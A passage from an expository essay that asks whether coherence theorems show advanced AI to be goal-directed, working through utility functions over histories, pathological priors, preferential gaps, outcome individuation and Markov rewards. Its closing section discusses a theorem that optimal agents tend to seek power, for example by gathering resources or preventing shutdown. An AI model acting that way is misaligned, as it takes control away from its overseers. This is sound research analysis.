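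The theorem that allows this shorter description also rules out some preferences. If we could ask an agent to compare lotteries over histories, its answers could violate the axioms. For example, an agent would violate independence if it preferred history A to history B, but preferred a coin toss between B and C to one between A and C. No utility function over histories would fit those answers. Shah has accepted that the claim isn't vacuous if we know enough about what an agent would choose in hypothetical cases, but he still denies that coherence alone shows that AI is dangerous.

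We can't get those answers by watching the agent act. A history includes the agent's own actions, so in many of these lotteries chance would make the robot twitch left where its policy is to twitch right. The robot never gets to choose such a lottery. The philosopher James Dreier had earlier asked when two outcomes count as the same, and used that question to argue that nobody could reveal intransitive preferences through behaviour.

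### The same freedom in beliefs

Expected utility also depends on probabilities. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that pathological priors cause a similar problem. A prior is the set of probabilities an agent has before it observes anything. With a strange enough prior, an agent with an ordinary utility function could do anything and still maximise expected utility.

Suppose the robot's utility is the number of times it observes light in three steps. Let π be any of the 128 policies. Suppose also that the robot believes the next observation will be light with probability 1/2 as long as all its actions so far match π, and that after any mismatch the room will stay dark for the rest of the run.

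If the agent follows π, it expects 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 observations of light. It expects none if it departs from π at the first step, 0.5 if it first departs at the second, and 1 if it first departs at the third. Departing only after certain observations also lowers its expected utility. For example, a policy that differs from π in just one of its third actions has a 1/4 chance of reaching that point, where it loses 0.5, so its expected utility is 1.5 − 0.125 = 1.375. The policy π is therefore better than all 127 alternatives. The same construction works for each of the other policies, with the same utility function.

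The robot's experience won't correct these beliefs about what happens after a mismatch, because the robot never departs from π and so never finds out that the lights would have stayed on.

One might try to exclude such beliefs by requiring the agent to give some probability to a wide range of environments. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, does this in an extreme form. It chooses the actions with the highest expected reward under a universal prior, which gives some probability to every environment that a computer could simulate, and more to those with shorter programs. But the length of a program depends on the programming language, so there are many universal priors.

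In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter proved that this choice can determine everything the agent does. For any computable policy, some universal prior makes AIXI follow it, as long as the reward AIXI expects from doing so stays above a threshold, which can be arbitrarily small. They choose a language in which environments that punish any departure from the policy have very short programs. AIXI then believes that if it departs, it will probably never get another reward. It also gives the true environment some probability, but it never departs from the policy, so it never gets the evidence that would tell the two apart.

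So the claim that a machine maximises expected utility predicts something only if it requires a sensible utility function and also restricts what the machine believes. Restricting beliefs alone isn't enough, because the policy-matching function makes the machine's policy optimal whatever the machine believes.

### Universality as a virtue

Readers discussing Dewey's draft on the website LessWrong had already argued about whether this is a fault. One said that every computable agent has a utility function, and called this the beauty of using a general theory. A critic called Dewey's construction the "Texas Sharpshooter Utility Function", after the man who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the bullet holes. The critic objected that such a function can be worked out only in hindsight, so it can't help the agent choose or help an observer predict what the agent will do.

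The defenders were answering people who said that humans don't have utility functions. If that means no utility function fits human behaviour, then any function that fits is a counterexample, however trivial or silly. One defender gave the example of a person with a strong preference for sneezing at a particular second on a particular afternoon. But the same defender conceded that utility functions for irrational people become ridiculously complex, and that one could probably predict human behaviour better without them.

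Some respectable theories are universal in this way. Any computer program can run on a Turing machine, a simple imaginary computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. We learn nothing about what a particular program does from knowing this, but a single format for all programs lets computer scientists compare them and prove that no program can solve certain problems.

But Yudkowsky's argument is meant to predict how advanced machines will behave. A format that fits every possible machine can't do that, so the defence of universality doesn't help his argument.

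### Thornley's objection

Thornley objects to coherence arguments on different grounds. He argues that, contrary to what people often say, no theorem shows that an agent which can't be represented as an expected utility maximiser is liable to pursue dominated strategies. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem gives the conditions under which a utility function can represent an agent's preferences, but it doesn't involve losses. He makes the same point about several other results, including the complete class theorem that Yudkowsky cites. Money pump arguments do involve losses, but they aren't theorems, and their assumptions are debatable.

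Thornley's main target is completeness. Suppose an agent has to choose between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither. If it were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make it prefer the egg. But it might still have no preference between the album and the egg with the dollar. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and it violates completeness.

Now suppose the agent starts with the egg and a dollar. A trader offers to swap both for the album, and then to swap the album for the egg alone. The agent has no preference against either trade, so it might accept both and end up a dollar poorer, but its preferences don't require it to. Thornley proposes that the agent protect itself by never choosing an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. Having given up the egg and the dollar, the agent then refuses to trade the album for the egg alone.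 He argues that an agent can always follow this policy without acting against any of its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive and it knows what trades are coming.

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, who wrote a book on money pumps, replied that the agent has no reason to refuse the second trade. By then the egg with the dollar is no longer available, and in his view only the options still open should matter to a rational agent. Thornley answers that he is predicting what artificial agents will do. If they can avoid losses by remembering what they turned down, the threat of loss gives little reason to expect them to have complete preferences.

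Much depends on the dispute over completeness because Gustafsson uses completeness in his arguments for transitivity, continuity and independence, as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* notes. Other critics told Thornley that completeness seemed reasonable, and asked for an example of a capable and useful system without it. One answer was that closing every gap in one's preferences might not be worth the time it takes. Closing gaps carelessly could even create a cycle of preferences, and so a new money pump.

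One can prove narrower results by fixing in advance what the agent values. *A simple toy coherence theorem* does this for a deterministic world in which only the final state has value. Even there, every policy is optimal if every final state is equally good.

Thornley says that an agent with preferential gaps can't be represented as an expected utility maximiser, and Shah says that every agent can. These claims are compatible because Thornley and Shah count different things as outcomes. Thornley asks whether a utility function over eggs, albums and dollars fits all the agent's preferences. Shah allows utility to depend on the agent's whole history, including the offers it has turned down. The policy-matching function for Thornley's agent gives 1 to a history in which it gives up the egg and the dollar for the album and then refuses the egg alone. A money pump that worked against every agent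 with incomplete preferences would therefore be a reply to Thornley but not to Shah.

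## When two outcomes count as the same

Thornley and Shah disagree over a problem that philosophers and economists had already met in older puzzles about choosing holidays, fruit and gambles. In each puzzle, someone seems to violate an axiom of expected utility theory for a sensible reason, and the violation disappears once we describe the outcomes in more detail. Philosophers use the term fine individuation for counting two outcomes as different because of small differences, such as what else the person could have chosen. Without limits on fine individuation, any choice can be made to fit the axioms. Several writers have therefore argued that the theory constrains behaviour only if there are rules for telling outcomes apart, though they disagree about what the rules should be.

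### Maurice's holidays

The philosopher John Broome introduced Maurice in his book *Weighing Goods* (1991). When Maurice can either stay at home or visit Rome, he stays at home, because cities bore him. When he can either visit Rome or go mountaineering, he visits Rome, because mountains frighten him. But when he can either go mountaineering or stay at home, he goes mountaineering, because he thinks turning down mountaineering to stay at home would be cowardly. He thinks choosing Rome over mountaineering is cultured rather than cowardly.

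If there are three outcomes, Maurice's preferences form a cycle, like those of the agent with the apple, the pear and the quince, and no utility function fits them. Yet his reasons make sense. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, sets out the usual repair, which is to count staying at home as two outcomes, one cowardly and one not. Maurice then ranks

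home without cowardice > Rome > mountaineering > home with cowardice

and the utilities 3, 2, 1 and 0 fit all three of his choices.

But this repair also works for people whose reasons make no sense. Filipović's example is Herb, who buys shares and wants only the highest return. He prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of buying certain shares when certain others are on offer. If we count "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" as different outcomes, we can put the first at the top of Herb's ranking and the second at the bottom, which makes his preferences transitive, like Maurice's.

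Transitivity doesn't constrain choices between pairs of options if an option counts as a different outcome whenever the alternative to it is different. Suppose first that each option counts as the same outcome in every pair, and that someone chooses once from each pair of three options. There are three pairs, so there are 2³ = 8 possible patterns of choice, and transitivity rules out the two that are cycles. With four options there are six pairs and 64 patterns, of which only 24 correspond to a ranking, so transitivity rules out the other 40. Now label each option with the alternative to it. Three options become six labelled ones, each of which belongs to only one pair. No two choices have an outcome in common, so they can't conflict, and transitivity rules out none of the patterns. We can assign a utility of 1 to every labelled option the person chooses and 0 to every one they reject. This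 is the policy-matching utility function for an agent that sees one offer and acts once.

Broome called this the emptiness problem. Money pumps don't solve it. A trader could take Maurice from home to the mountains, from the mountains to Rome and from Rome back home, and charge him a penny each time. If "home" is one outcome, Maurice has paid three pence for nothing. If it is two, he may have bought a stay at home that he doesn't consider cowardly. Filipović points out that, in general, money pumps can help only if we already assume that the right outcomes are ordinary tradable goods.

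### Sen's guest

The economist Amartya Sen imagined a guest at a dinner table with a basket of fruit. If one apple is left, the guest politely takes nothing. If there are two, the guest takes one. Let x be taking nothing, y taking a particular apple and z taking another. If C(S) is the guest's choice from a set of options S, then

C({x, y}) = x and C({x, y, z}) = y

The guest takes nothing when the basket holds one apple, but takes an apple when it holds two. This violates the standard axioms of revealed preference theory, because adding a third option that the guest doesn't take shouldn't reverse the guest's preference between the other two. The conflict disappears if we count taking the last apple and taking an apple while leaving one for somebody else as different outcomes.

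Sen's paper also supports a version in which your choices form a cycle, recounted in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018). A friend lets you pick one of two desserts and eats the other. You take a big apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple. But between the two apples, you take the small one out of politeness.

In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, Sen (1993) called the idea of internal consistency "essentially confused", because nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. This is a problem for revealed preference theory, since an economist who records only what the guest took from each basket would have the same data for a polite guest and a muddled one.

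A longer menu can also convey information. In another of Sen's examples, a distant acquaintance invites you to tea and you accept. If the acquaintance had offered you a choice of tea or cocaine, you would have stayed at home. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, explain this by separating the option from its possible consequences. You might prefer tea in a house without cocaine to staying at home, and staying at home to tea in a house where people take it. You learn from the offer which kind of house you would be visiting. Even a strict critic of fine individuation should count these as two outcomes, since the houses really are different.

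For the apples, Bossert and Suzumura keep the original outcomes and change the rule of choice instead. They represent a norm as a list of prohibited choices, each pairing a set of options with one that the norm forbids choosing from that set. The guest's list has one entry, which forbids taking the apple when the alternative is nothing. The guest counts as rational if a single ranking explains his choices from the permitted options, and a ranking with apples above nothing explains them.

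Bossert and Suzumura work out which choices pass this test for a given norm, with almost no restrictions on what the norm can be. An observer who wrote the norm after seeing a person's choices could forbid everything the person didn't choose, so everyone would pass. To count a polite guest as consistent and a muddled one as inconsistent, we need evidence of the norm besides the choices it is meant to explain, as Sen argued.

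### The Allais choices

Maurice seemed to violate transitivity. The choices that Maurice Allais made famous violate independence instead. Yudkowsky's example with the coin and the switch used a simplified version of them. In *Prospect Theory* (1979), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky reported the answers of 72 people to each of two hypothetical questions about sums in Israeli pounds:

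- Would you rather have 2,400 for certain, or a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing? The certain 2,400 was the choice of 82%.
- Would you rather have a 34% chance of 2,400 or a 33% chance of 2,500, with nothing otherwise? The 33% chance of 2,500 was the choice of 83%.

Give nothing a utility of 0. Preferring the certain 2,400 requires

u(2,400) > 0.33 × u(2,500) + 0.66 × u(2,400)

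Subtracting 0.66 × u(2,400) from both sides leaves 0.34 × u(2,400) > 0.33 × u(2,500). But preferring the 33% chance of 2,500 requires 0.33 × u(2,500) > 0.34 × u(2,400). No utility function over amounts of money satisfies both conditions.

The two questions differ only in the outcome of a 66% chance that both options share, which is 2,400 in the question with a certain option and nothing in the other. Independence requires that this shared part make no difference to the choice. If every respondent had obeyed the axioms and none had been indifferent, the same percentage would have chosen the certain 2,400 as chose the 34% chance of it, but 82% chose the first and 17% chose the second.

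Someone who defends the popular choices can appeal to regret. If you turn down a certain 2,400 and get nothing, you have only yourself to blame. If you take a 33% chance of 2,500 and get nothing, you would probably have got nothing anyway. So we can count "nothing" and "nothing after turning down a certain 2,400" as different outcomes, with utilities of 0 and −0.5. Let 2,400 have utility 1 and 2,500 have utility 1.04. The expected utilities are then:

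| Option | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| 2,400 for certain | 1 |
| The gamble with a 1% chance of nothing | 0.33 × 1.04 + 0.66 × 1 − 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.9982 |
| 34% chance of 2,400 | 0.34 |
| 33% chance of 2,500 | 0.33 × 1.04 = 0.3432 |

Both popular choices now maximise expected utility. Without the regret, the gamble would score 1.0032 and beat the certain 2,400.

Regret doesn't excuse paying both pennies, though. Yudkowsky's agent paid one to move the switch before the toss and, after tails, another to move it back. An agent that wanted to avoid regret, and knew this about itself, would have foreseen that it would move the switch back after tails, so it would have left the switch alone and kept both pennies. To excuse both payments, we need to split the outcomes again, perhaps by supposing that the agent enjoys moving switches. If there is no limit on how finely we can individuate outcomes,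 we can always split them further.

### Dreier's imaginary choices

Dreier observed in *Rational preference* (1996) that the right meaning of "utility" depends on what we want decision theory for. To predict what companies will do, we could let it mean profit and test the theory against the evidence. Dreier wanted a theory of how people ought to choose. He argued that, for this purpose, fine individuation solves the original puzzles but threatens to trivialise the axioms, because no behaviour could then reveal intransitive preferences.

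To see why, suppose we want to prove that Maurice's preferences are intransitive even with home counted as two outcomes. We would have to show that he prefers mountaineering to the outcome "home when the alternative is Rome". We can't offer him that choice, because if we offer him mountaineering or home, the alternative to home is mountaineering. If we label each of the three holidays with its alternative, we get six options and 15 pairs of options. We could offer him only three of those pairs, and transitivity connects these three only through the other 12.

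Dreier's remedy was to apply the axioms to the impossible choices as well. He called preferences about such choices non-practical, and thought people could know their own fairly reliably by imagining the situation. Since Maurice prefers home to Rome and Rome to mountaineering, transitivity requires him to prefer home, without any cowardice, to mountaineering, and we can ask him whether he does. We can also ask whether he chooses mountaineering over home because of how those two options are related. If he hadn't noticed that his preferences were circular, or had noticed but didn't care, Dreier would still call them irrational.

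This gives transitivity something to rule out, but choices alone no longer reveal preferences, because the evidence now includes what Maurice would say about choices he can never make. Shah concedes that the axioms have content if we know enough about an agent's hypothetical choices, but this has the same limitation, and it is hard to see how we could ask a twitching robot Dreier's question.

The remedy has problems even for people. Mamou describes Mauricette, who makes the same three choices as Maurice for different reasons. She prefers mountaineering to staying at home because she loves skiing, and Rome to mountaineering because she loves the city. But she prefers home to Rome, because she gets homesick if she goes to Rome when she could have stayed at home. For her, Rome should count as two outcomes, and home as one. If she were asked Maurice's question, she would say she prefers mountaineering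 to home, and so fail a test that he passes. We could fix this by asking about all the labelled options, but Mamou thinks it is implausible to require so many comparisons before someone counts as rational.

Filipović makes the opposite complaint, that Dreier is too lenient. Herb could sincerely say that he prefers "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" to Volkswagen, and give the right answers to the other questions too. He would then pass Dreier's test even though his choices among the shares form a cycle. We can use Dreier's questions to find out whether someone really cares about the alternatives, but not whether they have a good reason to.

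### Broome's rule

Broome counts two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that could make it rational to prefer one to the other. He calls such a difference a justifier. Equivalently, he says, we can divide outcomes as finely as we like, as long as we require people to be indifferent between outcomes that don't differ in a justifier.

If it really would be cowardly of Maurice to turn down the mountains and stay at home, then staying at home is worse when he could have gone to the mountains. It is therefore a different outcome from staying at home when he couldn't, and his preferences are transitive. Otherwise, staying at home is the same outcome in both cases, and his preferences are irrational. Herb cares only about his return, and Fiat shares pay the same whatever else was on offer, so choosing Fiat is a single outcome and his preferences violate transitivity. Sen's guest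 obeys the axioms if there is reason to leave the last apple for someone else.

Feelings are harder to deal with. Even foolish regret is unpleasant, and that seems a good enough reason to avoid it. But if foolish feelings count, Herb could escape criticism by feeling terrible whenever he bought Fiat instead of Volkswagen. Filipović imagines a different Maurice, who would watch a documentary about mountains at home and feel silly for having turned down the real ones. Filipović argues that we can't tell whether feeling silly is a justifier until we have decided whether Maurice can rationally treat the two ways of staying at home as different, which is the question the rule was supposed to answer. He thinks Broome would need a list of the feelings that rationality allows.

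So Broome's rule restores content to the axioms, but applying it requires judging which preferences are rational, and part of the axioms' appeal was that they avoided such judgements. Broome makes this point in *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993). The philosopher David Hume held that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger. A moderate Humean agrees that no preference is irrational on its own, but holds that some combinations of preferences are.

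Broome argues that nobody can consistently be a moderate Humean. If we can divide outcomes however we like, the requirement of consistency allows every pattern of choice, and the moderate Humean has to accept them all. If we can't, we must say that some preferences are irrational on their own, such as a preference between two ways of buying the same shares, and then we are no longer Humeans.

Mamou replies that Broome expects decision theory to do something outside its scope. The theory starts with a description of a choice and assumes that the description includes everything that matters to the person choosing. The statistician Leonard Savage built this requirement into his version of expected utility theory in 1954. If home, Rome and mountaineering are a complete description of what Maurice cares about, then he is irrational, but if he also cares about cowardice, that description is incomplete.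 Mamou leaves the choice between the two descriptions to a separate theory, which philosophers have yet to develop.

This defends the axioms against the charge that they are empty, but it doesn't help anyone predict behaviour with them, because prediction requires knowing the right description before seeing the choices. Filipović points out that it also doesn't deal with Herb. He cares a great deal about which shares are on offer beside Fiat, so a description that includes everything he cares about makes his preferences transitive. Filipović expects any rule based on what the agent cares about to have the same problem, because whatever makes someone choose in a circle is something they care about, and is therefore also a reason to count the outcomes as different.

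Filipović suggests that we stop splitting outcomes and accept that transitivity is required only in some areas of life. Then we could presumably criticise Herb's investments without criticising Maurice's holidays. But we would still need to decide which areas require transitivity, and we can't work that out from the axioms, just as we can't work out from them whether Maurice is a coward.

### Wei Dai's rule for machines

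Asking what a twitching robot should rationally prefer tells us little. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, suggested an empirical question instead, to rescue Yudkowsky's argument that optimisation tends to remove wasteful behaviour. An optimisation process is anything that pushes towards some results over others, such as an engineer or a training procedure. Wei Dai counted behaviour as wasteful if it was a clear loss by the standards of the process that made the agent.

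Wei Dai therefore proposed grouping universe-histories together if no optimisation process in the part of the universe that we can affect, or that can affect us, is likely to distinguish between them. Each group is an outcome, so every universe-history in it gets the same utility. He added that decision theorists commonly think of outcomes this way, as broad possibilities that people might care about. Unlike a restriction to world states, the rule lets utility depend on how something happened, as long as someone is likely to care.

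The robot in a room that is always light has eight possible sequences of three twitches. Nobody is likely to care whether it twitches left, left, right or right, left, left. All eight sequences therefore belong to one group, and any utility function over groups must give them the same utility. This rules out the policy-matching function, which gives 1 to the robot's actual sequence and 0 to the other seven.

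The robot still maximises expected utility, but only because all its policies tie. To get a prediction, we need something that people care about. Suppose there is a vase beside the robot, and a right twitch at the third step knocks it over. Suppose too that the light is equally likely to be on or off at each step, and that people care whether the vase breaks but not about the light or the other twitches. The histories now fall into two groups, those in which the vase breaks and those in which it doesn't.

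Suppose a robot breaks the vase by twitching right at the third step, and does so only if its last observation was dark, which happens half the time. The robot would do better never to twitch right at that step if an unbroken vase has more utility, and always to do so if a broken vase has more. So it maximises expected utility only if the broken and unbroken vase have equal utility.

Of the 128 policies that choose the first action and then respond to what the robot observes, eight never break the vase, eight always do, and the other 112 break it after some observations but not others. Every one of the 128 was the best policy for some utility function over histories. If utility can depend only on whether the vase is broken, the claim that the robot is an expected utility maximiser that isn't indifferent to the vase rules out those 112. Wei Dai's rule doesn't provide the condition about indifference,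 so we have to add it, because otherwise the constant function still fits every policy.

The grouping also depends on which people and machines are around. If an engineer were testing the robot's motors with a particular sequence of twitches, that sequence would no longer belong with the others. A capable machine whose goal was to twitch in a certain pattern would be an optimisation process that distinguished that pattern from the rest. To merge the histories, we have to assume that such machines are unlikely, but whether advanced machines will have strange goals is part of what the argument was meant to settle.

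Ngo replied to Wei Dai by quoting Shah's point that we know nobody would make an agent with a really weird utility function only from facts about the builders. Ngo added that if we rely on facts about which goals to expect, coherence arguments don't help much. He had made a similar point about sorting outcomes by the features that humans consider important. The standard arguments are mathematical, and "features that humans consider important" isn't a mathematical concept.

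The vase example mostly supports Ngo and Shah. We got a prediction only after assuming what people care about and that the robot isn't indifferent to it, and neither assumption came from a theorem. The requirement to maximise expected utility still contributed something, because neither assumption by itself rules out a robot that breaks vases only in the dark.

Wei Dai replied that the slogan "sufficiently optimised agents appear coherent" then has a reasonable, non-trivial reading, and that it might even be a surprising prediction. He said he wasn't sure what larger conclusion Yudkowsky meant to draw from it. On this reading, the slogan is a prediction about which differences the makers of advanced machines will care about, and how thoroughly they will remove behaviour that is wasteful by those standards.

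## Utility over states of the world instead of histories

Wei Dai's rule merges universe-histories that nobody is likely to tell apart. A simpler restriction lets utility depend only on states of the world, not on what the agent did to reach them. One reader of Shah's essay thought Yudkowsky had meant this, since *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* is about states of the world. Another suggested assuming that the state contains no log of the agent's actions, so that the policy-matching function has no recorded actions to compare with the policy.

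Shah replied that defining utility over states is an extra assumption, since the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem works equally well with histories. He thought the assumption might be reasonable, but it rests on an intuition about what AI systems will be like.

### A cycle with a fee

Suppose the world has three states, A, B and C. At each step the agent can stay where it is for nothing or pay a penny to move on, from A to B, from B to C, or from C back to A. This agent always moves. Let c be the utility of a penny, with c greater than 0. If each move shows that the agent prefers the new state to the old one by more than the fee, then

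u(B) − u(A) > c
u(C) − u(B) > c
u(A) − u(C) > c

Adding the three lines gives 0 > 3c, which is impossible. No ranking of the states fits this behaviour.

Going round in circles isn't the best plan for an agent with utilities over states, even if it looks ahead. Such an agent might pass through a bad state to reach a good one, so a single move needn't reveal a preference between two neighbouring states. But suppose the agent receives the utility of its current state at every step and wants the highest long-run average. Circling gives it the average of the three utilities minus the fee c, while staying in the best state gives it the highest of the three, which can't be less than their average. If A, B and C have utilities 1, 2 and 3 and c is 0.1, circling earns 1.9 per step and staying in C earns 3. Without the fee, circling would match staying only if all three states had the same utility.

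A utility function over histories fits the behaviour easily. Suppose the agent starts in A and gets a point for being in B after the first step, C after the second, A after the third, and so on round the cycle. Circling earns 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 per step. Each step off this schedule loses a point and avoids at most two fees, so circling is the best policy. One of Shah's readers suggested a function like this, which depends only on the current state and the time, not on the agent's whole history.

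### Ngo's two definitions

Ngo examined the choice between states and histories in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). The axioms constrain preferences at a single moment, but Yudkowsky's argument is about what we would see an agent do over time. Ngo therefore gave two definitions of coherence for observed behaviour.

In the first definition, an outcome is a world state, and a new one occurs at every step. An agent's behaviour is coherent if some utility function u over states makes every choice it made the best one available, taking later steps into account. The value V(s) of being in state s has to satisfy

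V(s) = u(s) + maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

where s′ is the next state. In words, the value of a state is its own utility plus the expected value of the best way to continue from it. Reinforcement learning researchers call this a Bellman equation. Ngo assumed an endless run with no discounting, and stipulated that none of the totals become infinite.

In the second definition, an outcome is a universe-history, and only one ever occurs. Any set of observed choices is therefore coherent, because we can always write a utility function that fits it, like the policy-matching one.

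Ngo compared the definitions using a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. The money stands for anything the traveller values. Under the first definition, the traveller has paid to end up where they started, so they are incoherent if they could have stayed put. Under the second, the traveller may simply prefer universe-histories that contain a round trip. Yudkowsky uses such trips as examples of incoherence, so Ngo concluded that Yudkowsky couldn't have had universe-histories in mind. But Ngo knew of no compelling argument that advanced machines would care about states rather than histories.

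The first definition also assumes that the traveller's tastes stay the same. Someone who wanted to be in San Jose in the morning, Berkeley at noon and San Francisco in the evening might have good reason to buy all three tickets. Ngo said that no coherence theorem requires an agent to keep one utility function, but he didn't rely on this point. He expected very capable machines to keep their goals stable, because the better an agent is at getting what it wants, the more it stands to lose if its goals change. One reader disputed the claim about theorems, arguing that an agent that could foresee a change in its goals would do better to bargain with its future self than to let the two work against each other.

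Ngo later added a note saying that he was no longer confident the two definitions were useful, though he stood by the general argument.

### Goals that states leave out

The first definition rules out the round trip, but it also rules out some sensible goals. Ngo gives the example of an author who wants at least one person to read her book every year for the next thousand years. No snapshot of the world is enough to determine whether she has succeeded, because by the last year the record of whether anybody read the book in year 500 may be missing or falsified.

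The author wanted the book to be read every year for 1,000 years, and she would take a small chance of that over the certainty of 999 years. Giving a point for each year in which someone reads it doesn't capture this preference, because a run with one missed year gets 999 points, almost as many as the 1,000 for a perfect run.

No points system of this kind can capture her wish. To prove this, suppose the wish covers only two years, with utility 1 if the book has readers in both years and 0 otherwise. Let r be the utility of a year with readers and n the utility of a year without them. Two years without readers must total 0, so n = 0. One year of each must also total 0, so r = 0. But then two years with readers total 0, when they should total 1. Using different numbers for each year doesn't help. The total for two years with readers plus the total for two years without would still have to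 equal the sum of the totals for the two mixed cases, which would make 1 equal to 0.

Another example, which Shah suggested to Ngo, is a musician who wants to play a great song all the way through. She wouldn't be satisfied if she played only the last note and falsely believed she had played the rest. Ngo thought that many moral views also concern histories, such as the views that people should follow rules or act from good character, and that almost everyone relies on such views to some extent. Drexler's proposals include limits on how much time or computing power a machine may use on a task, and these limits also concern histories.

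One objection is that the laws of physics are reversible, so a complete enough snapshot would reveal the past, including whether anyone read the book. Ngo replied that our expectations about AI shouldn't depend on physics at that level, and that if a snapshot did contain the whole past, preferences over states would have all the problems of preferences over histories.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved more general results about what such restrictions leave out. A Markov reward can depend on the current state, the action the agent takes there and the state that follows, but on nothing earlier. They asked which tasks a designer can convey to a learning agent with such a reward. One type of task is a set of acceptable policies, where the reward has to make every policy in the set optimal and every other policy worse. They proved that some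 sets have no such reward. In their simplest example, an agent on a grid may choose any direction but must then keep moving in it, and the state records only the agent's position.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) explains that if two policies are optimal, so is any policy that follows one in some states and the other in the rest. The four acceptable policies are always up, always down, always left and always right. If all four are optimal wherever the agent starts, then every direction is optimal in every cell. On a grid of nine cells, that makes all 4⁹ = 262,144 policies optimal, including those that zigzag. To distinguish a zigzag from a straight line, the reward would have to depend on the agent's previous move.

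Such failures also occur outside contrived cases. Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and tested 200 sets in each setting. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and failures became more common as the acceptable policies became less alike. Abel and colleagues also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments without any single reward working in all of them. The policy-matching function avoids this problem because it makes its policy optimal in every environment.

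A Markov reward can still depend on the agent's current action, so it can reward whatever a policy does if the policy depends only on the current state. To rule out pointless behaviour, a utility function must therefore depend on the agent's actions and past only through their effects on the state of the world.

### Indifference and memory

Even with both restrictions, a constant utility function makes all behaviour optimal. The argument about the cycle depends on the assumption that a penny has positive utility. If the traveller cares about neither cities nor money, the round trip is as good as staying at home.

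Ngo thought that superintelligent machines were unlikely to be indifferent to the effects of most of their actions, so we could perhaps exclude utility functions with too many ties. But someone would have to decide how many is too many. A reader suggested a less subjective reason for excluding them. If we draw utilities at random from a continuous range, the probability of a tie is zero. But the utilities of real agents need not resemble random draws, and a machine built to sort letters, for example, may well be indifferent to almost everything else.

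Ngo's last objection is that nobody ever returns to exactly the same state. The traveller arrives back in San Francisco a little older, perhaps sunburnt, with new memories and the sun in a different place. If we call this state San Francisco′, the ranking

San Francisco′ > Berkeley > San Jose > San Francisco

fits all three purchases. The same move works for any series of choices, so the first definition ends up excluding nothing either.

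In everyday life we treat two states as the same if they differ only in what someone remembers. If you refuse an ice cream and accept the same offer a second later, Ngo would take that as evidence of incoherent preferences, even though accepting the second offer leaves you with both an ice cream and a memory of having refused one. But we can't always ignore memories. It can make sense to visit a worse place and come back if you learn something useful there, in which case the memory is all you gain.

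In the twitching robot example, the number of policies that can be optimal depends on what the state records. Suppose each twitch moves the robot's arm one notch left or right, and utility depends only on the arm's final position. After three twitches there are four possible positions, one for each possible number of left twitches. If no two positions have the same utility, only 12 of the 128 policies can be optimal, the same 12 as when utility depended on the number of left twitches.

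If we add a memory chip that records every twitch and every reading from the light sensor, there are 64 possible final states, one for each complete history. The policy-matching function is then a utility function over final states, so each of the 128 policies can be optimal again. Banning ties doesn't change this, because we can give the eight histories that match a policy slightly different utilities close to 1, and the other 56 slightly different utilities close to 0.

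For reasons like these, Shah doubted that world states would rescue Yudkowsky's argument unless they were coarse enough to include only features humans care about. Ngo reached a similar view. To predict behaviour, he recommended replacing formal coherence with Shah's informal notion of goal-directed behaviour. That notion is openly subjective and doesn't exclude goals people actually have.

### Letting in some of the past

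Some readers looked for a restriction between these extremes. The reader who favoured world states proposed letting utility depend on how long the agent spends in each state, but only in proportion to the time. An agent that prefers an hour in A to an hour in B then can't also prefer two hours in B to two hours in A. The simplest function of this kind is

U = Σₛ u(s) · T(s)

where T(s) is the total time spent in state s. This excludes paying to go round the cycle, because staying in the best state always gives a higher total. It also excludes the schedule that rewarded circling, under which an hour in B was worth more at some times than at others.

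Contrary to what the reader thought, such functions don't capture everything we care about. If each state is a note being played, the musician's song gets the same score with its notes in any order, because reordering them doesn't change how long she spends on each. Most people who like holidays also have preferences that these functions can't represent, such as preferring a week in Rome to a week at home, but a year at home to a year in Rome.

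Another option is to let each state cover a period of time instead of an instant. This came up after someone told Ngo that the more distant an agent's goal is, the more its behaviour should look like that of an agent that cares about states, because most of its actions are only means to that goal. Ngo replied that the same would be true with states that extend over time. A state lasting a few minutes could contain the whole song. The author's book would need a state lasting a thousand years, and with states that long, a great deal of pointless behaviour would again count as maximising utility.

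Krueger described the general approach as grouping histories together and treating each group as a single outcome. World states are one way of grouping them, and Wei Dai's partition is another. The choice of grouping can greatly change what we should expect a maximiser to do.

### What the choice of domain predicts

Many arguments that advanced AI is dangerous include the claim that machines with almost any goal would seek power, for example by gathering resources or preventing people from switching them off. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith, Shah and colleagues, 2019) proves a version of this claim for agents whose reward depends on world states. It measures an agent's power in a state by how well the agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions.

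To see how the result works, imagine a robot choosing between a left and a right room, each with a lamp and three buttons. In the left room, the buttons do nothing, so the lamp stays dark. In the right room, they turn the lamp red, green or blue. The robot enters one room, presses one button and stops. There are four possible end states, one in the left room and three in the right.

Suppose the robot cares only about which of the four end states it reaches, and we draw each end state's utility independently from the same continuous distribution, such as the uniform distribution from 0 to 1. Ties have probability zero, and each end state is equally likely to be the best. Three of the four are on the right, so going right is optimal with probability 3/4.

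Suppose instead that we draw a utility for each history of actions and observations. There are six histories, because pressing the first dead button and pressing the second count as different histories even though the lamp stays dark either way. Three begin with going left and three with going right, so going right is optimal with probability 1/2.

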